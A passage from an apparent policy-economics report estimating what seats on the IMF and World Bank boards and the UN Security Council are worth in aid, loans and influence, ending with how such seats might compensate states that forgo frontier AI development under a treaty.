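The favour reading still fits the evidence somewhat better. The increase is clearest in conditions on poverty, the environment and institutions, and powerful states that wanted to punish or control a board member would have little reason to choose higher social spending. Directors' presence at their own countries' negotiations also supports this reading. But the evidence comes from two drafts of a working paper whose main explanation changed within seven months. Luongo proposed each explanation after seeing that the number of conditions went up, and he says in the August draft that theory alone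 could have predicted either an increase or a decrease.

### Fewer conditions for Council members

Temporary members of the Security Council seem to get about 30 percent fewer conditions on their IMF loans, whereas Luongo finds that governments with a seat on the IMF's own board get more. One explanation is that a shareholder that wants a Council member's vote offers relief that most governments would accept, while a government with its own director can ask for the particular conditions it wants. Luongo suggests that governments may prefer fewer conditions when they can't influence them and more when they can.

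The two studies also cover different loans. Dreher and colleagues found the relief for Council members most clearly in programmes for the poorest countries, the concessional programmes that Luongo leaves out. His equations control for Council membership, so they offer a check on that finding. In years with a programme, African countries had about 10 percent more conditions when they were on the Council than when they were off it, with a confidence interval from 4 percent fewer to 27 percent more. A 30 percent reduction lies well outside that range. The relief may therefore be limited to certain loans or regions, and the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

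Dreher and colleagues treat fewer conditions as a reward, while Luongo treats more conditions as one. This makes a seat hard to price even if both findings are right, because researchers can't count a change in the number of conditions as a gain or a loss until they can tell which conditions a government wanted.

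## What states pay to win, keep or grant a seat

Switzerland neither receives aid nor borrows from the IMF or the World Bank, so a seat can't bring it a premium in aid or loans. Yet it has spent money for decades to keep a place on both boards. Such spending gives a second measure of what a seat is worth, one that also works for rich states. A government that knowingly pays $10 million a year for a seat must value it at that much or more. Whoever takes the money must value what they give up at that much or less, and the price can be far from either value.

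### The Swiss constituency

When Switzerland prepared to join the two institutions in the early 1990s, its government thought ordinary membership would bring little influence. A country that accepted "a folding chair" would "never get back to the table", according to a document cited in *Swiss Foreign Policy, 1992*, by the Swiss diplomatic archive Dodis. The boards were creating a 23rd seat for Russia, and Switzerland saw a last chance to claim a 24th. It needed other states' votes to fill the seat, so it recruited Poland, Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, a group that became known as "Helvetistan". By 2017 the group had 3.11 percent of the votes, according to *Multilateral Accent* (2017), a newsletter of the Swiss aid and economic agencies, SDC and SECO.

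In *Foreign aid and global governance*, Vreeland (2011) found statistical evidence that Switzerland gave more aid to the poor states that supported it. In 2008, about $94 million of the $758 million it gave to independent countries, or 12 percent, went to the six poor members of its group, which by then included Serbia and Tajikistan. Those six had less than 1 percent of the world's population.

Some of the $94 million would have gone to the six countries anyway. Vreeland estimates that membership of the group accounted for $71.4 million a year, which was less than 0.015 percent of Swiss GDP, or about $9.40 for each resident (quoted in AidData's *The Politics of Foreign Aid Allocation*, 2011). If both figures cover the same aid, the six would have received about $23 million without the group, so membership roughly quadrupled their Swiss aid. The average gain was about $12 million a year per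 country. After inflation, that is a little over half of the $16 million a year that Kuziemko and Werker estimated for a Security Council member, but it doesn't stop after two years.

The estimate comes from one donor and a handful of recipients, and Switzerland had other reasons to help them. In 2011 its government defended its cooperation with the group by citing stability, security, and economic and energy interests. Jean-Daniel Gerber, the first Swiss director at the World Bank, said one of the largest benefits of leading the group was the chance to take part in its members' development after the Soviet Union fell. Some of the extra aid may therefore have come from the closer relations the group created, not from an effort to pay for votes.

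The $71.4 million bought more than two seats. AidData's *Politics of Aid Allocation Redux* (2011) notes that nearly the same countries elect Switzerland to the council of the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects. Switzerland also gave $2.5 million, and later another $5 million, for the IMF to advise five members of the group on economic reform, according to the IMF (2001). A count of Switzerland's direct aid would probably miss these payments.

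Switzerland gave Poland posts rather than money for its support. Poland left Italy's constituency to join Switzerland's, and in return it got the position of alternate director. In Dodis' *Memorandum of Understanding concerning the cooperation of Poland and Switzerland* (1992), it agreed to vote for the Swiss candidate. As Poland's economy grew, it got more for its support. Under a later agreement, the Swiss Federal Council's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two countries were to take turns as IMF director every two years from 2014, and Switzerland offered to pay for up to five extra staff in the directors' offices if the institutions would not. At the World Bank, Poland now holds the directorship for two years and Switzerland for four, under a 2016 arrangement described in the Swiss Federal Council's *New Swiss representative at the World Bank Group*. Switzerland kept the group's place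 on the IMF's committee of ministers, where its finance minister still spoke for all ten members in April 2026. The 2008 estimate is therefore for a stronger position than the one Switzerland has today.

### Campaigns for the Security Council

Rich states also compete for temporary seats on the Security Council. The costs they report are modest and hard to compare:

| State | Election | Reported cost | What the figure covers | Votes |
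|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2020 | €860,000 | Launch event, promotion, travel | 128, won |
| Norway | 2020 | 34 million kroner ($3.6 million) | Direct costs | 130, won |
| Canada | 2020 | C$8.7 million | Operating costs and salaries | 108, lost |
| Austria | 2026 | About €20 million | Whole candidacy | 131, won |

Ireland's government told parliament that its €860,000 compared favourably with the €1.5 million Canada had spent (Oireachtas, 2022). Canada's figure is close to the C$2.4 million in operating costs in records obtained by the Canadian Taxpayers Federation (2021), a group that campaigns against government waste. Canada spent another C$6.2 million on salaries, and the bills for a trip to Africa later took its total above C$10 million. Ireland's list of expenses also omits salaries, so the real cost of its campaign may have been several times higher. The Norwegian Ministry of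 Foreign Affairs' *Security Council campaign costs* (2020) likewise gives only direct costs.

The €20 million figure for Austria comes from a question in the Austrian Parliament, which cites press reports and earlier official answers. In a 2025 parliamentary debate, a speaker praised the government for openly calling the money a campaign budget. During Austria's previous candidacy, in 2008, the foreign minister told parliament that there was no special budget, which the speaker said was not quite right.

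A campaign can fail, so its cost understates what the seat must be worth to justify the expense. If Austria's €20 million raised its chance of winning from one in three to two in three, the seat had to be worth at least €60 million. But some of the money may have bought other things. The Austrian member of parliament Gudrun Kugler argued that even a losing campaign would advertise the country as a trustworthy partner.

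Austria will not get extra aid for sitting on the Council, so it must want something else for its money. Kugler spoke of shaping decisions on human rights, weapons of mass destruction and the crises that drive illegal migration. The foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that a country of Austria's size would be in particular danger if the law of the jungle replaced international law, according to the Austrian Embassy in Washington's *FM Meinl-Reisinger Launches Campaign for Austrian UN Security Council Candidacy*. The spending shows that the motive is real, which the statements alone would not, since politicians defending a budget would say such things anyway. It also shows that a state can act on this motive without spending much. Spread over the two-year term, €20 million comes to about €1 a year for each Austrian.

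Governments might pay far more if money could reliably buy votes. The ballot is secret, so a state can accept a favour and vote for someone else. Germany, with Europe's largest economy and six previous terms, finished 27 votes behind Austria and 30 behind Portugal in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, suggested that Germany had lost votes over its support for Ukraine and might also have lost some over its commitment to Israel, PassBlue (2026) reported. A few African diplomats also pointed to Germany's votes on Palestine in the General Assembly. Germany had entered the race later than Austria, which announced its candidacy 15 years ahead, so Germany's policies may not have decided the result. If they did, Germany would have had to change its policy on Ukraine or Israel to win the seat.

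Aid to other governments may be a larger hidden cost. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, used data on every Council election since 1960 and on aid from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. States that gave more aid were more likely to win. But large donors also tend to have more embassies and closer ties with poor countries, which could win them votes without any aid. Earlier work on 180 elections between 1970 and 2005 found that foreign aid did not predict election. It found that populous countries won more often and that states broadly followed a norm of giving each country its turn.

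A better test of vote buying is whether a government raises its aid while campaigning. Bernhard Reinsberg found that some do, according to a summary of the research on the blog Think UN (2019). More experienced donors increased the aid they gave directly, while less experienced ones relied more on money they gave to international organisations for specific purposes. The effect appeared only in some channels and circumstances, so a candidate's aid budget can't simply be added to the cost of its campaign.

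### Buying votes at the World Bank

At the World Bank, donors have offered money for IDA in return for more shares, and so more votes, in the IBRD. *Buying Influence?* (Xu 2015) traces these deals through archives and interviews. In the early 1980s Japan had the world's second largest economy but was only the IBRD's fifth largest shareholder. Britain, under Margaret Thatcher, wanted to give less to IDA without being blamed for a shortfall. In the funding round that ended in 1984, Britain cut its share of donor contributions by 3.4 percentage points, Japan raised its share by 4.05 points, and Japan replaced Britain as the IBRD's second largest shareholder. Britain kept second place at the IMF and its own director at the Bank. The United States supported the deal after Japan agreed to open up its financial markets.

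Japan asked for more votes in the next round. It threatened to cut its share of IDA's funding from 18.7 to 12 percent if it didn't get them, and offered an extra payment if it did. Italy and Canada then made bids of their own. The US government wanted a larger IDA to help with the debt crisis in developing countries, so it gave up two percentage points of its IBRD votes:

| Buyer | Votes gained | Extra money for IDA | Price per percentage point |
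|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.50 points | $450 million | $300 million |
| Italy | 0.32 points | about $206 million | about $640 million |
| Canada | 0.18 points | about $86 million | about $480 million |

The extra money combines one-off payments with increases in Italy's and Canada's regular portions of the $11.5 billion fund. It leaves out what the buyers then paid for the shares. Japan seems to have got the best price, but if its threat was serious, the United States also protected about $770 million of regular Japanese funding, which would bring the price to about $810 million a point. Even that price was a smaller burden on Japan than it seems, because the yen had risen so much that a contribution more than 50 percent larger in dollars was only 8 percent larger in yen.

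The United States could accept a low price because it gave up little that mattered to it. It insisted on raising the majority needed to amend the Bank's founding articles from 80 to 85 percent, so it could still block amendments alone with 18.91 percent of the votes. Other donors were more troubled by Italy's bid, because a single payment would buy a permanent gain in votes.

In 2016 the Bank's members agreed on a formula that explicitly links votes to money. A state's target share depends 80 percent on the size of its economy and 20 percent on its contributions to IDA, with the last three rounds making up 80 percent of the IDA part. In an invented example, donors give $20 billion in each round and a state raises its contribution by 1 percent of that total, or $200 million. After three rounds it has spent an extra $600 million, and its target has risen by about 0.16 points (1 × 0.8 × 0.2).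 At that rate, one point costs about $3.75 billion. The 1987 prices of $300 million to $810 million would be roughly $0.9 billion to $2.4 billion today. The formula only sets a target, which other shareholders can ignore.

### Why large shareholders won't sell

The Bank's articles make it hard to move votes from one state to another. Suppose a bank has 100 shares, of which state A holds 20. If the bank sells ten new shares to state B, A's share falls to 18.2 percent. The World Bank's articles let A demand two of the ten new shares, which keeps it at 20 percent. This is A's pre-emptive right, and if every member uses it, nobody's share changes. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, add that an increase in capital to shift votes also needs three quarters of the voting power. They interviewed more than a dozen directors and Bank staff about why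 the largest shareholders resist such shifts:

- The United States wants to keep its veto over amendments and its custom of choosing the Bank's president, and it does not want China to gain more than a marginal share.
- Germany, France and Britain each have a director of their own. If votes followed the size of economies, India would overtake all three, and only Germany would keep a seat to itself.
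- Japan refuses to fall behind China. One person told Vestergaard and Wade that Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea".

Rich states as a group also want to keep their majority. One of their directors asked Vestergaard and Wade, "Since when do the customers control a bank?" Developing countries proposed that the formula count the interest they pay on their loans as a contribution to the Bank, but most shareholders rejected the idea.

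The changes in voting shares have been small. Between 2008 and 2010 the Bank moved 4.59 percentage points of its votes to developing and transition countries, a group that also includes South Korea and Singapore. In 2018 it issued about 500,000 new shares, more than a fifth of the existing total, and moved another half a point. China's share rose from 4.45 to 5.71 percent, and almost every other country's share changed by less than a tenth of a point.

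Some developing countries never paid for the new World Bank shares they were offered in the 2010 reform, often because their parliaments hadn't approved the purchase. Largely as a result, developing countries' share of the votes, which should have been 47.19 percent after the reform, had slipped to 46.9 percent by 2018. Vestergaard and Wade suggest that poor countries have little incentive to buy. Unlike a larger IMF quota, extra shares in the World Bank don't let a state borrow more. A seat on the Bank's board may bring a country more IBRD lending, as Kaja and Werker found, but a few more votes in a group that shares a director probably won't. China took up almost all of the shares that others had left.

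### Africa's third seat

Adding a seat to a board can give a region more voice without taking votes from anyone. The World Bank created a third seat for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010. The IMF did not agree to do the same until the end of 2023, and its new African director took office in November 2024. Macky Sall, then president of Senegal, had argued that the large institutions would become less effective if they did not give African states more say.

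The large shareholders gave up little by granting African states a third IMF seat. In December 2023 they agreed on the IMF's latest review of quotas, which increased its capital but left the distribution of votes unchanged. African states therefore got a third director but no larger share of the votes. The extra director could still matter a good deal if Luongo is right that directors get their way by negotiating with staff and threatening to dissent, since three directors can join more negotiations than two.

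At the World Bank, most African states gained little from the third African chair. It was meant to relieve the two directors who each represented more than twenty countries, but Angola, Nigeria and South Africa took the chair for themselves. According to Bretton Woods Project, the other two directors still represent 23 and 22 countries, with no more staff than a director who represents one or two. If each group rotated its directorship equally, a member of the small group would hold it one year in three, and a member of the largest group one year in 23. Vestergaard and Wade report that the IMF regards the Bank's third chair as an example of how not to add one.

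### The 2025 shareholding review

The Bank reviews its members' shares every five years. The 2020 review changed nothing, although it found that four countries were under-represented by more than 100 percent. When the 2025 review began, the United States, Britain, China and India all had fewer votes than the formula would give them, while Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela had more, according to Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review*. Britain probably counts as under-represented because the formula rewards its large contributions to IDA. Moving shares towards the formula would help some of the richest members as well as China and India, and would not necessarily produce the balance that developing countries have asked for.

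By September 2025 the Bank had not published the report on options that it had planned for that spring. Vestergaard and Wade thought that the members might settle for an increase in basic votes. These give each of the 189 members only about 0.03 percent of the total, so doubling them would add no more than about 1.4 percentage points for the 48 states in the three African groups combined. Even this would need the consent of the United States, because it requires amending the Bank's articles.

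Vestergaard and Wade also outline a trade like the one of 1987. China would give IDA much more money in return for more votes, and the United States would pay less while keeping its veto and the right to choose the president. They speculate that President Trump might like such a bargain. The United States would have much less room to give up votes than it had in 1987. It holds just under 16 percent of them and can give up less than one point before losing its veto, unless members raise the required majority again.

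### Votes as a way to keep members

Shareholders may also grant votes to stop dissatisfied members from leaving or taking their business elsewhere. Carnegie and Clark (2020), in *In the Shadow of Intervention*, collected the reforms the IBRD announced between 1944 and 2018 and combined them with data on how well it performed in each country. US allies benefited from reforms more often than other states. States outside the US alliance network benefited mainly when the Bank was performing poorly in their countries. Carnegie and Clark argue that these states might otherwise withdraw their support or set up a rival lender, so the Bank offers them small concessions, such as more votes or senior staff positions.

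China's gain in 2018 fits this account, since it had opened a rival bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, two years earlier. Carnegie and Clark also cite the political scientist Phillip Lipscy, who argues that the World Bank redistributes votes more often than the IMF because it faces more competition. A government can borrow for a road from several development banks, but in a financial crisis it has few alternatives to the IMF. That may be one reason Africa got its third seat at the IMF more than a decade after it got one at the World Bank.

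The finding covers reforms of every kind, though, not only changes in votes. It is good evidence that weak performance brings concessions to states that are not US allies, but it doesn't show how often those concessions involve votes or how large they are. A state that has no rival lender and can't plausibly threaten to leave would have little to bargain with, even if the Bank served it badly.

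## What the extra money is worth to the state that receives it

A dollar of premium is rarely worth a dollar to the country that receives it. Most of the extra money from the World Bank and the IMF comes as loans that the country has to repay. Some of it would have arrived anyway, only later. The government may also spend it in ways that do its people little good or even harm them.

### The gift inside a $60 million loan

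The $60 million a year in extra IBRD loans that Kaja and Werker found for members of the World Bank's board is the largest average premium in dollars, and also the one where the sum lent says least about the benefit. The gift part of a loan, its grant element, is:

Grant element = 1 − (present value of all payments on the loan ÷ sum lent)

The present value of a payment due in t years is the payment divided by (1 + d)ᵗ, where d is the interest rate the government would have to pay elsewhere. For a loan with a fixed interest rate i, the formula simplifies to:

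Grant element = (1 − i/d) × (1 − P)

Here P is the present value of the principal repayments per dollar lent. The first bracket measures how much cheaper the interest is than elsewhere. The second grows the longer the government keeps the money. If i equals d, the grant element is zero however long the loan runs.

Three assumptions are necessary to apply this to the $60 million:

- The IBRD charges 6 percent. It paid 4.50 percent on a seven-year dollar bond in August 2026, according to the World Bank (2026), and it passes its borrowing costs on to its borrowers. The other 1.5 points are a rough allowance for the Bank's margin and for the higher cost of longer loans.
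- Investors would charge the same government 8 percent. This is a guess at what a middle-income state with a mediocre credit rating would pay.
- The government pays only interest for four years and then repays the principal in 31 equal yearly instalments. The average dollar is then outstanding for 20 years, which is about as long as World Bank's *IDA21 Terms* (2026) allow for loans at IBRD rates.

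With these numbers, P is 0.269, so the grant element is (1 − 6/8) × (1 − 0.269), or about 18 percent. On a $60 million loan, that is a gift of about $11 million. The government saves $1.2 million in interest in each of the first five years and less each year after that, as the debt shrinks. The savings total $24 million over 35 years, but they are worth only $11 million today because most of them come late.

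The result depends heavily on the market rate. The table shows the gift in the same $60 million loan at other rates, and for a loan that the government repays within 15 years:

| Rate investors would charge | Repaid over 35 years | Repaid over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0 | 0 |
| 7% | $5.9 million (10%) | $4.1 million (7%) |
| 8% | $11.0 million (18%) | $7.8 million (13%) |
| 10% | $19.0 million (32%) | $14.3 million (24%) |

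Some governments are in the first row, or above it. Around 2020 investors lent to China at 0.35 to 0.70 percentage points above US Treasury rates, less than the IBRD charged, so an extra IBRD loan contained no gift for China, although it may have brought useful technical advice.

A government that investors distrust would gain more, but even at a market rate of 15 percent, the gift in the 35-year loan would be only about half of the amount lent. That half overstates the benefit, because investors charge 15 percent partly to cover the risk of default. A government that might default on a bond but would always repay the World Bank gives up the valuable option to default when it borrows from the Bank instead.

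The $11 million figure also holds only if the country would never have received the loan without the seat. If the seat only brings the loan forward by two years, the country gains from receiving the $11 million gift two years earlier, which is worth about $1.6 million at a discount rate of 8 percent.

The calculation would fail for a government in a financial crisis if no investor would lend to it at any rate. Without the loan, it might have to stop importing medicine or fuel, so the loan's benefit would have little to do with interest savings. The IMF lends to such governments more often than the IBRD does, so the grant element probably understates the value of IMF loans.

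### When investors react badly to a loan

An IMF loan can also affect what a government pays its other lenders. Approval often reassures investors because it suggests that the government will carry out reforms. One of Andresen's *Essays on lending by the International Monetary Fund* (2021), written with Jan-Egbert Sturm, compares temporary members of the Security Council with other IMF members, using monthly data from 1993 to 2019. When the IMF approved a programme for a temporary member, the interest rates on the country's bonds rose, its currency lost value and its stock prices fell. Approvals for other countries produced no such reaction.

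The result is an average. Markets reacted badly to a programme for Pakistan while it was on the Council, but well to one for Peru. Andresen and Sturm's explanation is that investors expect a political loan to come with weaker reforms. But Council members that turned to the IMF may have been in deeper trouble than other borrowers, in which case the seat did not cause the reaction.

If the seat did cause it, the cost could cancel much or all of the gift. Suppose a government receives an IMF loan that includes a gift worth $9 million, and in the same year has to replace $2 billion of old bonds with new ten-year ones. If its interest rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point, it pays an extra $5 million a year for ten years, which is more in total than the gift was worth.

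### Slower growth and less democracy

In *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009) made the much stronger claim that serving on the Council makes countries poorer and less free. They published the final version in 2010 as *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*.

The argument starts with the extra aid that members receive. A government that depends on taxes needs a productive economy, and to have one it must give people some freedom. A government with money from abroad can pay its supporters without a productive economy or that freedom. Extra aid should therefore do the most damage in autocracies, where a leader needs only a small group of supporters to stay in power.

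Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured how much income per person grew between the year a country was elected to the Council and the fourth year after, when it becomes eligible again. Members' incomes grew by 5.2 percent, while incomes elsewhere grew by 8.7 percent. Members also became slightly less democratic while other countries became slightly more so, and members' press restrictions rose by 3.1 points more than other countries' on a 100-point scale.

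Members might differ from other countries in ways that affect growth, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also compared each member with the four non-members closest to it in population, income and level of democracy. The table gives the difference after four years:

| | All members | Democracies | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | −2.5 points | +0.7 points | −5.0 points |
| Democracy (0 to 1) | −0.020 | +0.021 | −0.055 |
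| Press restrictions (0 to 100) | +2.6 | −0.2 | +5.8 |

All three results for non-democracies are significant at the 5 percent level, and none of the results for democracies is. For all members together, only the effect on income is significant. Further regressions give a similar pattern, but the estimated sizes vary widely. A fully autocratic member is estimated to lose 3.9 points of growth over four years compared with its own past, and 7.0 points compared with other countries in the same region and year.

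If these losses are real, they are much larger than the premium. A country whose income grows by 5.2 percent instead of 8.7 percent ends up about 3 percent poorer than it would have been. In an economy of $10 billion, that is roughly $300 million a year, or nine times the $33 million (in today's prices) that Kuziemko and Werker estimated the average member receives in extra US aid.

The size of the loss is also a reason to doubt that the aid caused it. An extra $33 million is a third of a percent of a $10 billion economy. To cause a loss nine times as large, the aid would have to change how the government behaves, for instance by letting it put off reforms or crack down on opponents.

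The timing also fits the theory poorly. In the matched comparison, members' growth was only 0.4 points behind after two years, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So most of the damage appeared in the two years after the term, when US aid had largely fallen back. Perhaps bad policies take a few years to do harm, but income could also fall simply because the extra money stopped, ending a temporary boost.

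### Whether aid or the seat did the damage

Bashir and Lim's *Misplaced Blame* (2013) tests whether aid was responsible by looking only at members whose aid did not rise during their term. If extra aid had caused the harm, these countries should have done about as well as non-members, but they still did worse. The gap was again largest in non-democracies.

Bashir and Lim offer two other explanations. A government on the Council may fear international punishment less and so adopt harmful policies it would otherwise avoid, which means the seat could do harm without any money changing hands. Or the way countries win seats may favour those that are about to do badly, in which case the seat does no harm and the original finding is selection bias.

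Their test works well against the narrow claim that aid caused the damage, but less well against the broader claim about easy money, because a donor can pay a member through a lender instead. Nigeria won a seat in 1977, and its aid fell sharply over the following years, but its foreign debt rose from 4 percent of national income in 1976 to 20 percent in 1981. A study that looked only at aid would class Nigeria as a member that received no extra money. Not all of that debt was a reward for the seat, since many governments borrowed heavily in those years.

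Selection bias is a serious possibility for the findings on democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that population was the strongest predictor of election to the Council, while income, aid and closeness to the United States had little or no effect. But countries where democracy had declined over the previous four years were significantly more likely to win a seat. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith trace this to eleven countries, mostly African, and dismiss it because African states take turns. Three of the eleven (Panama, Guyana and Kuwait) are not African, and Africa's rotation has never been strict enough to rule out that a government's politics affect its chances. If countries often start sliding towards autocracy before they are elected, the slide may continue afterwards for reasons unrelated to the Council.

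The finding on growth is better supported. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found no difference in growth between future members and other countries before the election, and Bashir and Lim confirmed that members did worse. Council terms are therefore probably linked to weak growth in autocracies, but the cause is unsettled, and it would be rash to subtract $300 million from the value of a seat.

*Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth* (Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring, 2018) found that a given amount of aid does less for growth if a donor commits it while the recipient is on the Council. This is a narrower finding than that members grow more slowly. It also held within Africa alone, where rotation makes selection less of a worry.

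The claim that a dollar of premium does less good than a dollar of ordinary aid is easier to believe than the claim that the premium does harm, because it requires only ordinary waste. A donor that wants a vote has less reason to insist on a good project or to stop paying when the project goes wrong. Such waste does not imply that the premium leaves people worse off than no money would. The smaller claim is more useful for pricing a seat, because it justifies a discount on the premium. The size of the discount would depend on how much good ordinary aid does, which economists still dispute.

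### Why a government may value money that does its people little good

Extra aid may do little for the average citizen because the government directs it to favoured places. *Trading Favors* (Berlin, Desai and Olofsgård, 2022) compared where World Bank money went inside countries on and off the Security Council, and found that membership shifted it towards regions with political ties to the leader. The likely reason is that large donors want the government's support and are reluctant to argue with it about where the money goes.

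This loss is different from waste. A road in the president's home region may be perfectly good, but people elsewhere get none of the benefit. If a poorer region needed the road more, the country gains less from the money than it could have.

Extra money can be worth more to a leader when it goes to a small group than when it is spread evenly. Suppose a country of 20 million people receives an extra $33 million. If the government divides it equally, each person gets $1.65, too little to change anyone's loyalty. If it goes to 5,000 army officers, officials and businesspeople, each gets $6,600. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith make essentially this argument, which would explain why Kuziemko and Werker found larger gains for autocratic members.

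Loans widen the gap between the leader's interest and the country's. The $60 million IBRD loan discussed earlier contains a gift of $11 million for the country. A leader who expects to leave office in five years, and does not care what happens afterwards, counts only the first five years of payments, which have a present value of about $16 million. The loan is therefore worth about $44 million to the leader, four times what it is worth to the country. Few leaders are that short-sighted, and a responsible finance ministry would object, but a government near the end of its time in office will tend to overvalue loans.

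A government may also want a seat for reasons other than money. Smith and Vreeland (2023), in *UN Security Council membership*, argue that elected members attract the attention and protection of the great powers, and are therefore less likely to be attacked. Citizens and leaders both benefit from protection against attack, so their interests mostly coincide here. None of the dollar estimates includes the value of this protection.

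A seat therefore has at least two values. One is what the population gains, which is the gift element of the money minus waste and whatever the vote costs. The other is what the government would give up to keep the seat, which could be much higher. Studies of aid and lending don't measure either one directly.

### The premiums in current dollars

The published sums are in dollars of different years. US consumer prices are now roughly 2.08 times their 1996 level, so $16 million in 1996 dollars is about $33 million today. The multipliers for the other years are about 2.14 for 1995, 1.51 for 2008 and 1.50 for 2010. Kaja and Werker give no price year for the $60 million in their abstract, so the table uses 2010, the year of publication. If they used an earlier year, the sum in today's dollars would be higher.

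Dreher and colleagues give the average premium in US aid as 18 percent, without a dollar sum. Eighteen percent of the $26.45 million yearly average in Kuziemko and Werker's data is $4.8 million. The two studies define aid differently, so this is only a rough lower figure to compare with the $16 million.

Dreher and colleagues' result for members that always voted with the United States is consistent with a seven-percentage-point higher chance each year of getting an average IMF loan of about $600 million. That is $42 million a year in extra expected lending, which the table does not adjust for inflation. If the IMF charges 4 percent interest, investors would charge 10 percent, and the government repays half the loan after four years and half after five, the grant element is 21 percent, or about $9 million a year.

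The gift value is an upper limit for aid, because US aid in these data includes loans as well as grants, and the waste and favouritism described above would reduce what the population gets from either. The table does not include seats on the IMF's board, because Luongo found that countries holding them got more conditions but no larger loans, and nobody has estimated what a condition is worth in money.

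| Premium | Published sum and price step | Sum per year, current dollars | Gift value per year | Duration | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aid to Council members, Kuziemko and Werker | $16m × 2.08 | $33m | Up to $33m | Election year and two-year term | Moderate to weak: significant only at 10 percent, and sensitive to how years without aid count |
| The same, in a year of major crises | $45m × 2.08 | $94m | Up to $94m | Single years within the term | Moderate that busy years bring more, weak on how much |
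| US aid to Council members, at Dreher and colleagues' 18 percent | $4.8m × 2.08 | $10m | Up to $10m | Two-year term | Moderate to weak: significant only at 10 percent, but much stronger for members that vote with the US |
| UN aid to Council members | $1m × 2.14 | $2m | Up to $2m | Two-year term | Weak: indistinguishable from zero in an average year |
| IMF loans to Council members that always vote with the US | $42m, unadjusted | $42m | About $9m | Two-year term, mostly the first year | Moderate that votes matter, weak on the sum |
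| IBRD loans to World Bank board members | $60m × 1.50 | $90m | About $16m (range $9m to $28m) | Time on the board | Moderate to weak: governments may time their terms |
| IFC loans linked to a World Bank board seat | $6m × 1.50 | $9m | Small, and goes to companies | Time on the board | Weak: wide margins of error |
| Swiss aid to a poor member of its constituency | $12m × 1.51 | $18m | Up to $18m | As long as the country stays in the group | Weak: one donor and six recipients |

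## What the findings imply for the price of AI restraint

To use a seat as compensation, negotiators would have to weigh its value against what the state gives up by holding back. A formula for the exchange rate does this:

E = [G/(1+d) + … + G/(1+d)ᵀ] ÷ [C/(1+d) + … + C/(1+d)ᴿ]

G is the gift value of the premium in one year, T the number of years it lasts, C the yearly cost of restraint, R the number of years of restraint and d the discount rate. E is the share of the cost that the seat covers, and money has to cover the rest. If the premium lasts exactly as long as the restraint, the discounting cancels out and E is G ÷ C.

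Nobody has measured C for any state, so the example below uses an invented cost of $1 billion a year and a discount rate of 8 percent. For G, it uses Kuziemko and Werker's estimate of US and UN aid to a temporary member of the Security Council, about $35 million in an ordinary year and $111 million in a year of major crises, in current dollars.

| | Ordinary year | Year of major crises |
|---|---|---|
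| Gift value of the seat | $35m | $111m |
| Share of the cost covered, if the premium lasts as long as the restraint | 3.5% | 11% |
| Share covered, if the state holds back for ten years and serves once | 1.3% | 4.3% |

The last row assumes the premium runs for three years (the election year and the two-year term), all of the same kind. It is the fairer comparison for a temporary seat, because a treaty on frontier AI would presumably outlast a two-year term. The ordinary-year figure may also be too high, since Dreher and colleagues' average premium of 18 percent would lower G to about $10 million and the share to 1 percent.

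The cost of restraint matters far more than the choice between these estimates. An ordinary seat covers about a third of a percent of the cost if restraint costs $10 billion a year, 35 percent if it costs $100 million, and all of it if it costs $35 million.

Against a cost of $1 billion, a seat seems to be worth little compared with money. States also spend relatively little on seats. Switzerland's extra aid to its constituency came to about $71 million a year, and Austria's whole campaign for the Council cost about €20 million. But the premium may be a poor guide to a seat's value, so these figures may not justify concluding that a seat is a poor substitute for cash, or that seats cost so little that a treaty should hand them out freely.

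### What a holder would accept to give the seat up

A member that takes money for some of its votes keeps its seat, its other votes, its access to information and its standing among other governments. A simple formula for the seat's yearly value to the holder is N + S − K, where S is the payment, K is the cost to the government of voting as the buyer wishes, and N is the value of everything else the seat brings. A government sells only if S is at least as large as K. A payment of $35 million therefore implies that K was at most $35 million, but it implies nothing about N.

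Suppose K is $10 million. If N is $5 million, the seat is worth $30 million a year to the government, a little less than the premium. If N is $300 million, the seat is worth $325 million a year, and the government would refuse to give it up for less. The aid statistics would be the same in both cases.

The premium may also be far below what the vote is worth to the buyer. If the United States would pay up to $500 million for a ninth vote, but several members would sell theirs for anything above $10 million, competition among them should keep the price close to $10 million. Buyers of Council votes have usually had several members to choose from, as the United States did when it lobbied six over Iraq in 2003.

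There is good evidence that N is often above zero. Kuziemko and Werker name access to information and influence over world affairs as reasons to campaign for a seat, and rich states campaign without any prospect of aid. The large shareholders of the World Bank have mostly refused to give up votes, and the United States has never given up its veto over amendments. But nobody has measured N in money, and campaign budgets give only a lower bound.

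For a state that gives up frontier AI, N could be unusually large. The state would rely on other governments to keep the most capable systems safe, and a vote on the rules would be one of its few means of protecting itself. The value of that vote would depend on whether it could affect decisions, so a seat on a body that only publishes advice would offer little protection, however grave the danger.

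### When a premium would carry over

A seat on an AI body would bring in money only if outsiders wanted to buy the holder's vote, as at the Security Council, or if the body's board had discretion over a fund, as at the IBRD.

Income from votes would probably be uneven, since the Council's members got roughly nothing extra from the United States in quiet years. An AI body that mostly adopted reports and standards would probably have many quiet years. One that voted on whether a powerful state had broken its promises would have busier years, and the United States and China might both bid for its members' votes.

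The holder must also want what the buyers offer, and the evidence on this has a large gap. Kuziemko and Werker's main sample leaves out every country that was rich in 2003, including Japan, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. These are among the states that could probably build frontier AI if the leading countries stopped. The IMF premium, too, appears only among low- and middle-income countries.

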